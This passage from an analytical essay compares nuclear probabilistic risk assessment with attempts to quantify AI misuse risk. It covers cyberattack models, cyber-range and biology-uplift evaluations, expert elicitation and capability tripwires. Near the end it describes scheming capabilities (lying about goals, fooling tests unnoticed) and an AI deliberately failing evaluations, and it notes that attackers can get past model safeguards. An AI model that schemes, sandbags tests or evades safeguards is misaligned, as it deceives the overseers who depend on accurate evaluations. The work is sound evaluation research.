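The most detailed attempt to join scenarios to numbers comes from SaferAI, a research organisation, and outside specialists. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a leading state's agents stealing missile designs. For each they estimated the expected yearly harm in dollars as a product:

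harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The number of attackers and the attempts per attacker together give the frequency of the initiating event, and the probability of success does the work of an event tree. To estimate it, they divided each attack into steps with the help of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods with 14 categories of activity. They assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step and asked for the chance of each step given success at the one before:

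P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

Murray and colleagues published one of the baseline models in detail. In it, a criminal group of about ten people gets into a small company through a flaw in its public web software, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The model uses 11 of the 14 categories as steps, and two of them almost never fail. They put the chance that a whole attempt succeeds without AI at about 10 per cent, so the other nine steps must succeed about 77 per cent of the time on average. The result is sensitive to that average, since 70 per cent would give 4 per cent overall and 84 per cent would give 21 per cent.

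They estimated the number of attackers much as an engineer works down a fault tree. Starting from about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services, they estimated that 200 were groups of the right size and that 80 of those attacked companies of this size. About 32 of the 80 would both steal and encrypt data, and about ten of those would get in through a software flaw, with a range from 1 to 40. They assumed that each group makes 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. At a 10 per cent success rate, this gives 200 successful attempts a year, with a range from about 8 to 2,000, before accounting for any effect of AI.

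The figure of 200 attempts rests on little data. Murray and colleagues had three estimates, which were 150 from how much work ten people can do, 350 from the number of successful attacks per criminal, and 400 from how often a group needs a payout to stay together. The last two come from dividing a number of successes by the assumed 10 per cent success rate, so both would double if the true rate were 5 per cent. Analysts of cybercrime have to guess how often attackers fail. Minarick and Kukielka had the opposite problem in 1982, with records of failures but not of successes.

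To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor in the ransomware model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve certain test tasks. The experts gave estimates, discussed them and estimated again. The researchers had approached 43 people to recruit these nine, and each expert had to make 50 estimates for the ransomware model alone. For the other eight models, a language model gave the estimates while playing several kinds of expert, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

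Expected harm came out higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower for espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the fall is an artefact, because the language model's ranges were narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline data, which lowered the averages. In the one scenario estimated by both human experts and the language model, the experts' estimates of how much AI raised the total risk were far higher, in places more than ten times as high. The two sets of estimates were close on the chance of success at each step but differed on quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage.

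Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the seven-out-of-nine result does not show that AI raises the risk of most cyberattacks. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer the models so that other experts can dispute individual entries. In that respect the work resembles a SPAR model, since two experts who disagree can find which assumption is responsible.

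### A five-step path

A hypothetical misuse path shows what happens when an analyst multiplies uncertain estimates. Suppose an attacker must get past an AI model's safeguards, obtain a workable plan, acquire the means, act without being stopped, and cause catastrophic harm. The analyst estimates that each step has a 0.3 chance of success.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe per attempt |
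|---|---|---|
| Each step 0.3, all independent | 0.3⁵ | 0.0024 |
| Each step 0.1 | 0.1⁵ | 0.00001 |
| Each step 0.6 | 0.6⁵ | 0.078 |
| Half the attackers have 0.5 at each step, half have 0.1 | (0.5⁵ + 0.1⁵) ÷ 2 | 0.016 |

If the analyst knows only that each step's probability is between 0.1 and 0.6, the answer can vary by a factor of almost 8,000. On the NRC's scale, the low end would be an ordinary precursor, and the high end would be 78 times the threshold for a significant precursor.

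The five estimates may not all be wrong in the same direction. If the true values were unrelated, and each were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6, about 90 per cent of the products would lie between 0.0005 and 0.017. That is a factor of about 34, only twice as wide as the NRC's range for Sequoyah Unit 2. But the errors are probably related, because an analyst who underestimates how capable an AI model is, or how careless the targets are, will probably underestimate several steps at once.

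The last row of the table shows a separate problem that arises even when every estimate is right on average. The average chance at each step is still 0.3, but the result is more than six times larger than 0.0024. Five out of six attackers who pass the first step are from the skilled half, so the later steps are easier for those who reach them. Skill is a shared cause here, like the one that disables both diesels. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that writes good malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection, but they report that most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Accounting for dependence means estimating the links between quantities, and there are ten pairwise links among five quantities and 45 among ten.

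The formula that Murray and colleagues use can handle this if the experts understand what they are estimating. In the example, the correct chances are 0.3 for the first step, then 0.43, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.50, because skilled attackers make up a growing share of those who remain. An expert who asks only what share of the people able to do one step could also do the next would answer 0.43 every time, and the product would be about 0.011 instead of 0.016. Conditioning on the previous step alone is exact only if nobody can reach that step without passing all the earlier ones.

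Suppose an attacker completes three steps before somebody stops the attack. An analyst could treat the three successes as certain, as the NRC does with a diesel that failed, and assign probabilities only to the last two steps. If the steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.3, the score would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. With probabilities from 0.1 to 0.6, it would lie between 0.01 and 0.36, which is still a wide range but hundreds of times narrower than the range for the whole path. Scoring an incident is easier than forecasting a catastrophe, for threat models as for plants, because the outcomes of some steps are already known. The links between steps still matter. With the mixed group of attackers, the score is about 0.25, since anyone who got through three steps is almost certainly skilled.

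### What counts as the accident

Core damage is a convenient end state because it comes before the harm and almost every path to a large release from the reactor passes through it. A Level 1 model can therefore stop there without predicting the weather or the evacuation. AI has no agreed equivalent. Barrett and Baum do not define the catastrophe they analyze, Murray and colleagues count dollars lost in a year, and developers set thresholds for abilities rather than harms.

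Legislators have begun to define an end state for AI. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, defines a catastrophic risk by its contribution to events that cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Any such threshold is a choice, and this one is no more arbitrary than a cladding temperature limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit looks to an outsider. So analysts can fairly answer the objection that AI has no end state, at least for misuse, where they can measure deaths and financial damage.

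However, the law's definition describes consequences for people, so it corresponds to the end of a Level 3 model. An analyst using it must estimate everything between the AI system and the casualties, including how well hospitals, banks or police respond. A cyberattack and an engineered disease need separate trees because they share no intermediate state comparable to an uncovered core. Counting casualties also does not help with a scenario in which humans have lost control of an AI system but nobody has died yet.

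### Missing safeguards and opponents who adapt

A risk model can score the loss of a safeguard only if it includes that safeguard. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing the developer's safeguards or by altering an AI model that anyone can download. They defended this assumption by noting that determined attackers could still defeat the safeguards of leading AI models. As a result of the assumption, their risk models can't score an incident in which a developer's filter failed. The estimated risk would be the same whether or not the filter worked, so the score would be zero.

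They suggest a simple fix, adding a fifth factor for the chance that an attacker gets access. That chance is hard to estimate. A monthly test shows roughly how often a diesel generator fails to start, because no one is trying to make it fail. But a filter that stops 99 out of 100 test attempts may stop none once someone has found and shared a trick that works.

An intelligent opponent also changes the calculation for broken equipment. In the toy plant, a diesel broken for 90 days scored only 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ because grid failures come at random. If someone who knew about the diesel could cut the power at will, the score would rise to 5 × 10⁻³, and how long the diesel had been broken would hardly matter. An attacker can also get around a new safeguard. Suppose the safeguard cuts the chance of one step in the five-step path from 0.3 to 0.15. This halves the chance of catastrophe if the attacker has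 no other way to complete that step. If the attacker has another method that works a quarter of the time, the chance of catastrophe falls by only a sixth.

The nuclear programme gives little guidance here, since it does not score attacks on plants. Analysts can build responses into a model, for instance by simulating attackers and defenders who react to each other. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it adds many more uncertain quantities. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they thought attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. Even a good model of current behaviour quickly goes out of date. Murray and colleagues give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which was once known for both stealing and encrypting data but increasingly only steals it.

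AI systems change even faster. NRC staff were giving each SPAR model a major update about once every seven years, which is tolerable for a plant that runs for decades. According to Murray and colleagues, a leading AI model solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks in one set of hacking tests in May 2024, and by October 2025 the best result they used was 55 per cent. They keep the steps of the attack fixed and let the probabilities depend on test scores, so a new AI model changes an input but not the tree. This works as long as AI only makes it easier for criminals to do what they already do. It fails when AI makes a new kind of attack possible. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any improvement still gives zero.

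Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists, who generally thought that analysts should revise a model whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new attack method. They also doubted that the few groups doing this work could keep up.

### Whether the list of paths is complete

Nobody has shown that a nuclear plant's event trees are complete either, and operating events have exposed gaps in them. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, asks only for a set of scenarios as complete as current knowledge allows, and recommends working with classes of scenarios because there are too many to list individually.

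Nuclear analysts have good reason to think they know the classes. A core is damaged only if heat leaves the fuel more slowly than the fuel produces it, and only a few safety functions prevent that. Surprises such as the broken insulator at Byron were new ways to lose one of those functions. AI harms have no physical condition like this in common. A general-purpose system can take part in almost anything people do with information, and analysts have no short list of safety functions, at least one of which must fail before a catastrophe can happen.

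Wisakanto and colleagues try to supply a substitute by having assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and the areas of life it could affect, instead of starting from the scenarios that people already talk about. This should catch more paths than brainstorming would. It still cannot show that none is missing, since a path may depend on a capability or a combination that nobody has listed.

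For the cyberattack models, by contrast, Murray and colleagues kept the number manageable by favouring attacks that had been common in the past and dropping those they thought unrealistic. This gives the models better data but makes them less likely to cover new kinds of attack. The researchers acknowledge that wholly new threats would need a different approach.

How much missing paths matter depends on what the model is used for. Jackson and colleagues conclude that models covering only some of the paths may give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but it cannot support a claim that a system is safe enough to release. Scoring an incident requires a less complete model than either use because, as at a nuclear plant, an omitted path matters only if the failed safeguard would have helped on it. If an incident fits no path, analysts can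 add one before scoring it, as the NRC's procedure requires. Because they will already know what happened, they will need to avoid making the incident look inevitable or unique. They can also reduce the problem of missing paths by modelling a single contained deployment, where there are fewer ways out and engineers know which safeguards they put on each.

### Expert judgement in 1975 and now

Early nuclear risk models also relied on judgement, so the common objection that the probabilities in AI threat models are opinions is not enough to disqualify those models. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had to use borrowed failure rates, and Paté-Cornell notes that the best experience available for the first nuclear plants came from naval submarine reactors. She argues that probabilities need not, and often cannot, rest on statistics, and that analysts should combine whatever evidence they have, including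 expert opinion, which she calls "both essential and controversial".

The reply answers the general objection, but the nuclear and AI cases still differ. Paté-Cornell advises using experts only for the parts of a problem in which they have real experience. The engineers of 1975 had worked with pipes, pumps and valves for decades, and the plants' operating records later showed where the estimates were wrong, as with the rate of small pipe breaks. An expert who estimates how an unbuilt AI system will help a state's hackers has no comparable experience, and may never learn whether the estimate was right.

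Some steps of a threat model can get that kind of test. Researchers can give novices a hacking task, let half of them use an AI model, and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues propose checking a risk model's estimates against such trials, one part at a time. But as Murray and colleagues point out, nobody can run a realistic trial with a leading state's spies. Nor can anyone measure the help from an AI system that does not exist. The steps that turn an attack into a mass-casualty event are even harder to test by experiment. Using language models as the experts would make estimates cheaper, but it would introduce its own circularity, because the estimator would be the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

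Rankings may be reliable despite some of this uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions, because two models may give different estimates of the expected damage and still show the same safeguard reducing it most. Minogue defended the 1982 list of nuclear precursors in much the same way. But agreement between models is weak evidence if they all rely on estimates from the same few experts or on the same test scores. The nine experts in the ransomware study had to judge, from descriptions of test tasks, how much an AI that could solve them would help a real criminal.

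## Could benchmarks measure progress toward harm?

AI companies and government institutes routinely test new AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Scores are easier to produce than threat models, and they rise visibly from one model to the next. If a rising score showed that a harm was getting closer, a regulator could follow the scores without needing an event tree.

A rise counts as movement toward a harm only if the harm has become more likely, by an amount that someone can estimate. Suppose an AI model's score on a hacking test goes from 50 to 70 per cent. People read such a change in three ways:

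- as a gain in skill, so that the model can now solve more puzzles of this kind;
- as a higher probability for one step of an attack, so that a criminal who uses the model would now get through that step more often;
- as a shorter distance to the end state, so that less now stands between the model and a successful attack.

A test can support a claim about skill with little other evidence. A claim about a step's probability also requires specifying the step and the kind of attacker, and knowing the success rate without AI. A claim about distance from harm requires knowing the whole path to it and the chance of reaching the end from each point. A CCDP measures this kind of distance, since it is the chance that the remaining safeguards will fail.

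Two kinds of validity bear on these claims. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its users think it measures, and predictive validity is how well its scores forecast a later outcome. The monthly tests of diesel 1B at Sequoyah measured whether the engine would start, but were a poor measure of whether it would run for 24 hours. To check predictive validity, engineers could compare test results with how diesels performed when plants lost offsite power. For a hacking benchmark, the equivalent checks are whether its puzzles resemble an attack on a real company, and whether criminals do more damage with the AI models that score higher.

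### A simulated attack with a defined end

The strongest candidate for a measure of distance is The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

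Unlike most benchmarks, this one has an end state, which is control of a network. That resembles core damage because it comes before the harm and can lead to many kinds of harm. AI models that average 16 of the 32 steps can have very different chances of reaching the end state, so the average doesn't show that a model is halfway there or has a 50 per cent chance of success. The table shows three hypothetical AI models, assuming that the steps come in a fixed order and a run ends at the first step it fails.

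| How the runs go | Average steps | Chance of finishing | Chance of finishing after completing 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run stops at the same obstacle after step 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step succeeds 95.3 per cent of the time | 16 | 22 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Half the runs finish, half fail at the first step | 16 | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |

The conditional probability in the last column corresponds to a CCDP and ranges from 0 to 100 per cent for the same score. Opus 4.6 did not finish in any of its ten runs. This practically excludes the bottom row, under which ten failures in a row would happen about once in 1,000 times, but not the middle row, under which they would happen about 9 per cent of the time. The average number of steps does not determine the conditional probability, but the institute could measure it by starting many runs from a network in which the first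 16 steps were already complete.

The share of runs that finish, by contrast, is a probability. For Mythos Preview it is 3 in 10, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent because there were so few runs. But it applies only under the test's conditions. The institute gave the AI model access to the network, so the figure leaves out how often attackers get in. The range also had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. Removing the toy plant's defences in the same way would mean removing both diesels, which would give a CCDP of 0.1 for a loss of offsite power, over 200 times the real figure of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴.

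Even mediocre defenders would change the result. If they had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, only about 19 per cent (0.95³²) of otherwise successful attacks would survive, and the success rate would fall from 3 in 10 to about 6 in 100. At 10 per cent a step, it would fall to about 1 in 100. The institute accordingly claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones.

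The number of steps also depends on how much computation the testers allow. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and the limit on this range was 100 million per run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that three of the five AI models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at the limit. Scores on some other benchmarks also rose with more tokens. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, but a larger limit made almost no difference on a medical benchmark.

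Nuclear analysts have a similar problem with diesels, which they handle by setting a fixed running time of 24 hours. Evaluators could set a token limit too, but the 24 hours represents a job the diesel has to do. The equivalent limit for an attack is the number of tokens a real attacker would use, and finding that number requires studying attackers.

In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten runs each, the confidence interval for 6 in 10 is about 26 to 88 per cent, which overlaps widely with the interval for 3 in 10. Those counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5.

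The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute built Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial control equipment, and the earlier version had failed it. But that version had got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

Neither range will be useful for long without defenders. Once an AI model completes a range on every attempt, a better model cannot score higher. The institute expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the most capable models and plans to add active monitoring and incident response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends the same additions, and also finds signs that models are close to the maximum score on simpler hacking puzzles.

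There is much less evidence on whether such scores predict harm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview after Anthropic released a successor. Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no cyber catastrophe had followed its launch. This is a fair objection to using a score to predict how soon a catastrophe will happen. But it is weak evidence against a link between scores and risk, because a catastrophe also needs a willing attacker, a way round the developer's safeguards and a vulnerable target. Similarly, if the toy plant ran for 90 days with a broken diesel and had no accident, that would not show that the diesel was unimportant.

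### Novices in a laboratory

A simulated network consists of software, as a real one does, but biology benchmarks consist of questions about work that people do by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether strong scores on such questions translate into success in a physical laboratory.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant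 ones. The judges did not know which group a sample came from. The language models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

At the time, leading models already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues used such benchmarks to choose the models for the trial. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

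The two groups' results differed by one person, and the trial is too small to show that language models do not help. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it includes both a fourfold reduction and a more than twofold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 per cent respectively. Both sets of predictions were far too high for both groups, but the ratios they imply, 2.1 and 2.3, lie inside the interval. The forecasters certainly misjudged how hard the work was for novices, but it is less clear whether they also misjudged how much AI would help.

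With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would require about 430 people in each group. As with core damage accidents, though on a smaller scale, the outcome that matters most is rare, so measuring it directly takes many observations.

Results for the separate tasks were more favourable to the language models. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the language model group completed the step. They pooled the data after the trial and estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical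 task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The group with language models therefore got further on nearly every measure, but no more of its members produced the virus from start to finish. A score based on completed steps would have shown clear progress, while a count of people who finished would have shown none, though that count rests on nine successes. AI may get people past the early steps while the hardest ones remain as hard as before, or a few more weeks might have turned the extra progress into extra completions. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations.

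The participants' records suggest why benchmark scores carried over so poorly. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to know what to ask and recognise a bad answer. In the cloning task, which involved assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with access to the models requested the right materials no more often than those without. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image to the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because much of the work depends on seeing how someone else does it. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have changed the result.

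The trial covers less than a real attempt to make a weapon would. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous process. They tested novices, and trained biologists might use language models better. The models are also more than a year old. For these reasons, the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial does show that, for these people and models, expert-level benchmark scores came with at most a modest gain in the laboratory, and nobody could have worked out the size of that gain from the scores.

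### Asking experts to convert the scores

Experts can try to translate a benchmark score into a probability. Researchers at SaferAI tried this on a single step of a cyberattack before using the approach in their nine cyberattack models. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) considered a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now has to create and install malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step, without AI, at 25 per cent.

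The test scores came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden string of text. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each task, which gives a rough scale of difficulty. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if this were the hardest task their AI could solve.

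Murray and colleagues invited 20 cybersecurity experts to a two-hour online workshop and split those who came into two groups. For each task, the experts had 15 minutes to give an estimate, discuss it with their group and give a final one. Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were asked. The table shows the final estimates of the remaining five.

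| Fastest human time for the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

For the hardest task, the estimates ran from 38 to 75 per cent. The groups had the same information but disagreed about construct validity. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought the puzzles are isolated problems, whereas writing real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals can use AI well. Running Cybench again could not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more tasks of this kind would not help, and recommend trials that measure how much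 an AI improves people's performance at the step itself.

The agreement within each group is weak evidence that either was right, because discussion influenced their members. One expert in Group A moved from 40 to 55 per cent on the four-hour task after the discussion. One in Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to ask whether a task resembled a real network instead of whether it was hard. If the experts had been divided differently, each group might have settled on other numbers. If the groups disagreed as much about each of the three probabilities in the full attack scenario, their overall results would differ almost sevenfold.

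The question was ambiguous, which caused some of the spread. The experts were not sure whether "can solve" meant once or every time, or how many attempts the AI had. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that AI models roughly doubled their success rate when they could keep submitting answers and learn each time whether they were right. A criminal writing malicious software gets some of this feedback, since the program either runs or does not, but may not learn that a defender has spotted it until it is too late to try again.

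Fastest solving times are also an imperfect scale. Group A's average estimate fell slightly between the 42-minute task and the two-hour one, and one member explained that the longer task was more tedious but needed less creativity. The experts also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. The scale also ends at the hardest task, so the published estimate for an AI that can solve everything on Cybench, 40 to 65 per cent, would be the same for any more capable successor.

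*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller version of the method that addresses some of these weaknesses. Each quantity in a threat model has its own benchmark task as an indicator, experts give a best guess and an interval for five levels of capability, and the two rounds of estimates take place over a longer period instead of in one afternoon. According to the paper, a formula that converts capability directly into risk would be desirable but is out of reach for now. The paper cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for relying on experts in the meantime.

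Hunter's adjustment for shared failures at Sequoyah was also a judgement, but it is a limited precedent. It changed one entry in a model that otherwise drew on failure records, and Hunter could show that the entry hardly mattered. In the malware study, both the baseline and the entire effect of AI came from judgement.

### Tripwires and what fixes their thresholds

A regulator may not need a probability if a test can give enough warning to act. Tripwire evaluations are meant to give this warning, and a certain result triggers a response that the developer has agreed to in advance. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six future capabilities that might justify preparing such commitments.

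The proposal closest to nuclear precursor analysis is in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, by Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They took the idea from the NRC's event trees. Their "precursory capabilities" are simpler skills that a dangerous capability requires, arranged in zones that lead up to a red line. They give the comparison of a thief, who cannot empty a vault without knowing how locks work, and cannot pick locks without good hand-eye coordination. Their main example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The zones for scheming start with the system's ability to reason about itself and achieve goals, continue through reasoning about human oversight and lying about its goals, and end with fooling tests without anyone noticing.

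A nuclear precursor is an event with an assigned probability, while a precursory capability is a property of an AI model. The zones show which skills an AI needs to cause harm, but they contain no probabilities, so they don't show how likely an AI with those skills is to cause harm.

A necessary skill can still be informative. If harm A cannot happen without skill B, the rules of probability give:

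P(A | B) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

Here P(B) is the analyst's estimate, before the test, of the probability that the AI has the skill. If the analyst was already 90 per cent sure, finding the skill raises the probability of harm by only about a tenth. If the analyst thought it only 10 per cent likely, finding it raises the probability of harm tenfold. So finding that a model "can achieve goals" is hardly a warning, because every useful AI system can, but finding that it can hide its goals under close oversight might be a serious one. In both cases the analyst needs a separate estimate of P(A) to know the current risk.

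A test showing that an AI lacks a necessary skill could be more valuable, because the missing skill would block the path completely. But McFadyen and colleagues showed that an AI model can fail a test simply because the testers stopped it too early. Scheming makes this problem worse. Pistillo and Stix list the ability to lie about one's capabilities among the later zones, and an AI that had reached that zone could fail on purpose. Low scores would therefore become less reliable as the danger grew.

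Google DeepMind's safety policy includes a form of tripwire called a critical capability level. Google DeepMind (2024) described setting these levels by studying the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then working out the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in it. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model is approaching a critical level. A later version of the framework gives these evaluations an alert threshold, a result that prompts action before a model reaches the critical level. Because the critical levels depend on an account of how harm could happen, the company needs some kind of threat model before it can choose the right test or score.

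The distance between the alert and the critical level also depends on how much a model could improve between two tests. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test. If the score never rises by more than 10 points between tests, an alert at 70 is early enough. If it can rise by 25, the alert has to come at 55, and more models will trigger it without being dangerous. Developers have to guess the largest jump between tests. The two versions of Mythos Preview show that this can be hard. The newer one had the same name, but within about a month of the earlier report it finished a range that its predecessor had never completed.

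Thresholds also depend on who sets them. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests that standards bodies could set them by consensus, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, producing a first version. Each company currently sets its own. Google DeepMind (2025) describes building wider assessments on the early warning evaluations, including an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added a new kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which now has one for stealth and situational awareness. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

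The NRC's threshold of 10⁻⁶ is also a policy choice, but it applies to one quantity, the probability of core damage, so it can be used for both a pump fault and a grid failure. Thresholds for hacking ability and biological knowledge have no common unit. To tell which of two alerts is more serious, one would have to estimate the harm each could lead to.

### Test results as entries in a model

Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model. They list developing a validated way to estimate real-world risk from laboratory tests among the tasks for future research.

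Someone who favors benchmarks could answer that evaluators should keep adding to the tests until nothing important is missing. The AI Security Institute plans to add network defenders to its cyber ranges. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scheme for scoring entire cyber operations instead of single tasks, on the grounds that a real operation can take an expert weeks or months. Hundreds of runs on a range with realistic defenders could give a good estimate of how often an AI takes over that kind of network.

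Such a range would still be part of a larger model. Someone has to decide which networks to simulate, and a threat model has to supply the number of attacks, the attackers' access to the AI and the damage. Someone also has to check that the simulated defenders behave like real ones, which requires a record of real attacks. Liu and colleagues similarly needed police records to tell which of their traffic simulators to believe.

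The Loss-of-Fluid Test experiments on a small reactor similarly helped nuclear engineers check success criteria, but the engineers still needed event trees to work out how likely an accident was. A monthly diesel test likewise gives a useful number because the fault tree shows where the diesel belongs and what else has to fail. An analyst could use the cell culture result from the laboratory trial in a threat model in the same way, entering 55 per cent for novices with the internet and 69 per cent for novices who also had the language models of mid-2025, with the uncertainty in both. The analyst could not do this with the scores from the biology benchmarks on which the same models had outperformed experts.

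## Could a theory of AI capability do what reactor engineering does?

The cell culture results apply only to the models in that trial. To fill in the same entry for next year's models, an analyst needs either another trial or a theory that predicts its result. Reactor engineers have such a theory and can use it to set success criteria before anyone builds the plant.

With an AI theory that did the same job, an analyst could determine which capabilities suffice for a given harm, in what order capabilities appear as developers build stronger models, and which will come next. Researchers have worked on parts of this. They can forecast how well a model will predict text and estimate how often it will show a rare behavior. They have also built scales that compare a task's demands with a model's abilities, and they have argued over whether skills appear suddenly.

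### Loss and the skills that come with it

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Loss measures how badly it does this. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. As developers add computation, data and adjustable parameters, loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly

L = L₀ + k × C^(−α)

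Here C is the amount of computation, L₀ is a floor on the loss, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Such curves are called scaling laws. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

Nobody has a formula for converting loss into skills. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists what the company's models could do at successive levels of loss on a fixed set of test data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the last two rows below. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

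| Loss | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Not yet reached; OpenAI expects new abilities but does not know which |

OpenAI could fill in each row only after training the model. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels, and adds that the company may not be testing for the next ones. He proposes that developers agree on levels of loss they will not pass until they can monitor their models better. These would be operating limits, like the 14-day rule at Calvert Cliffs.

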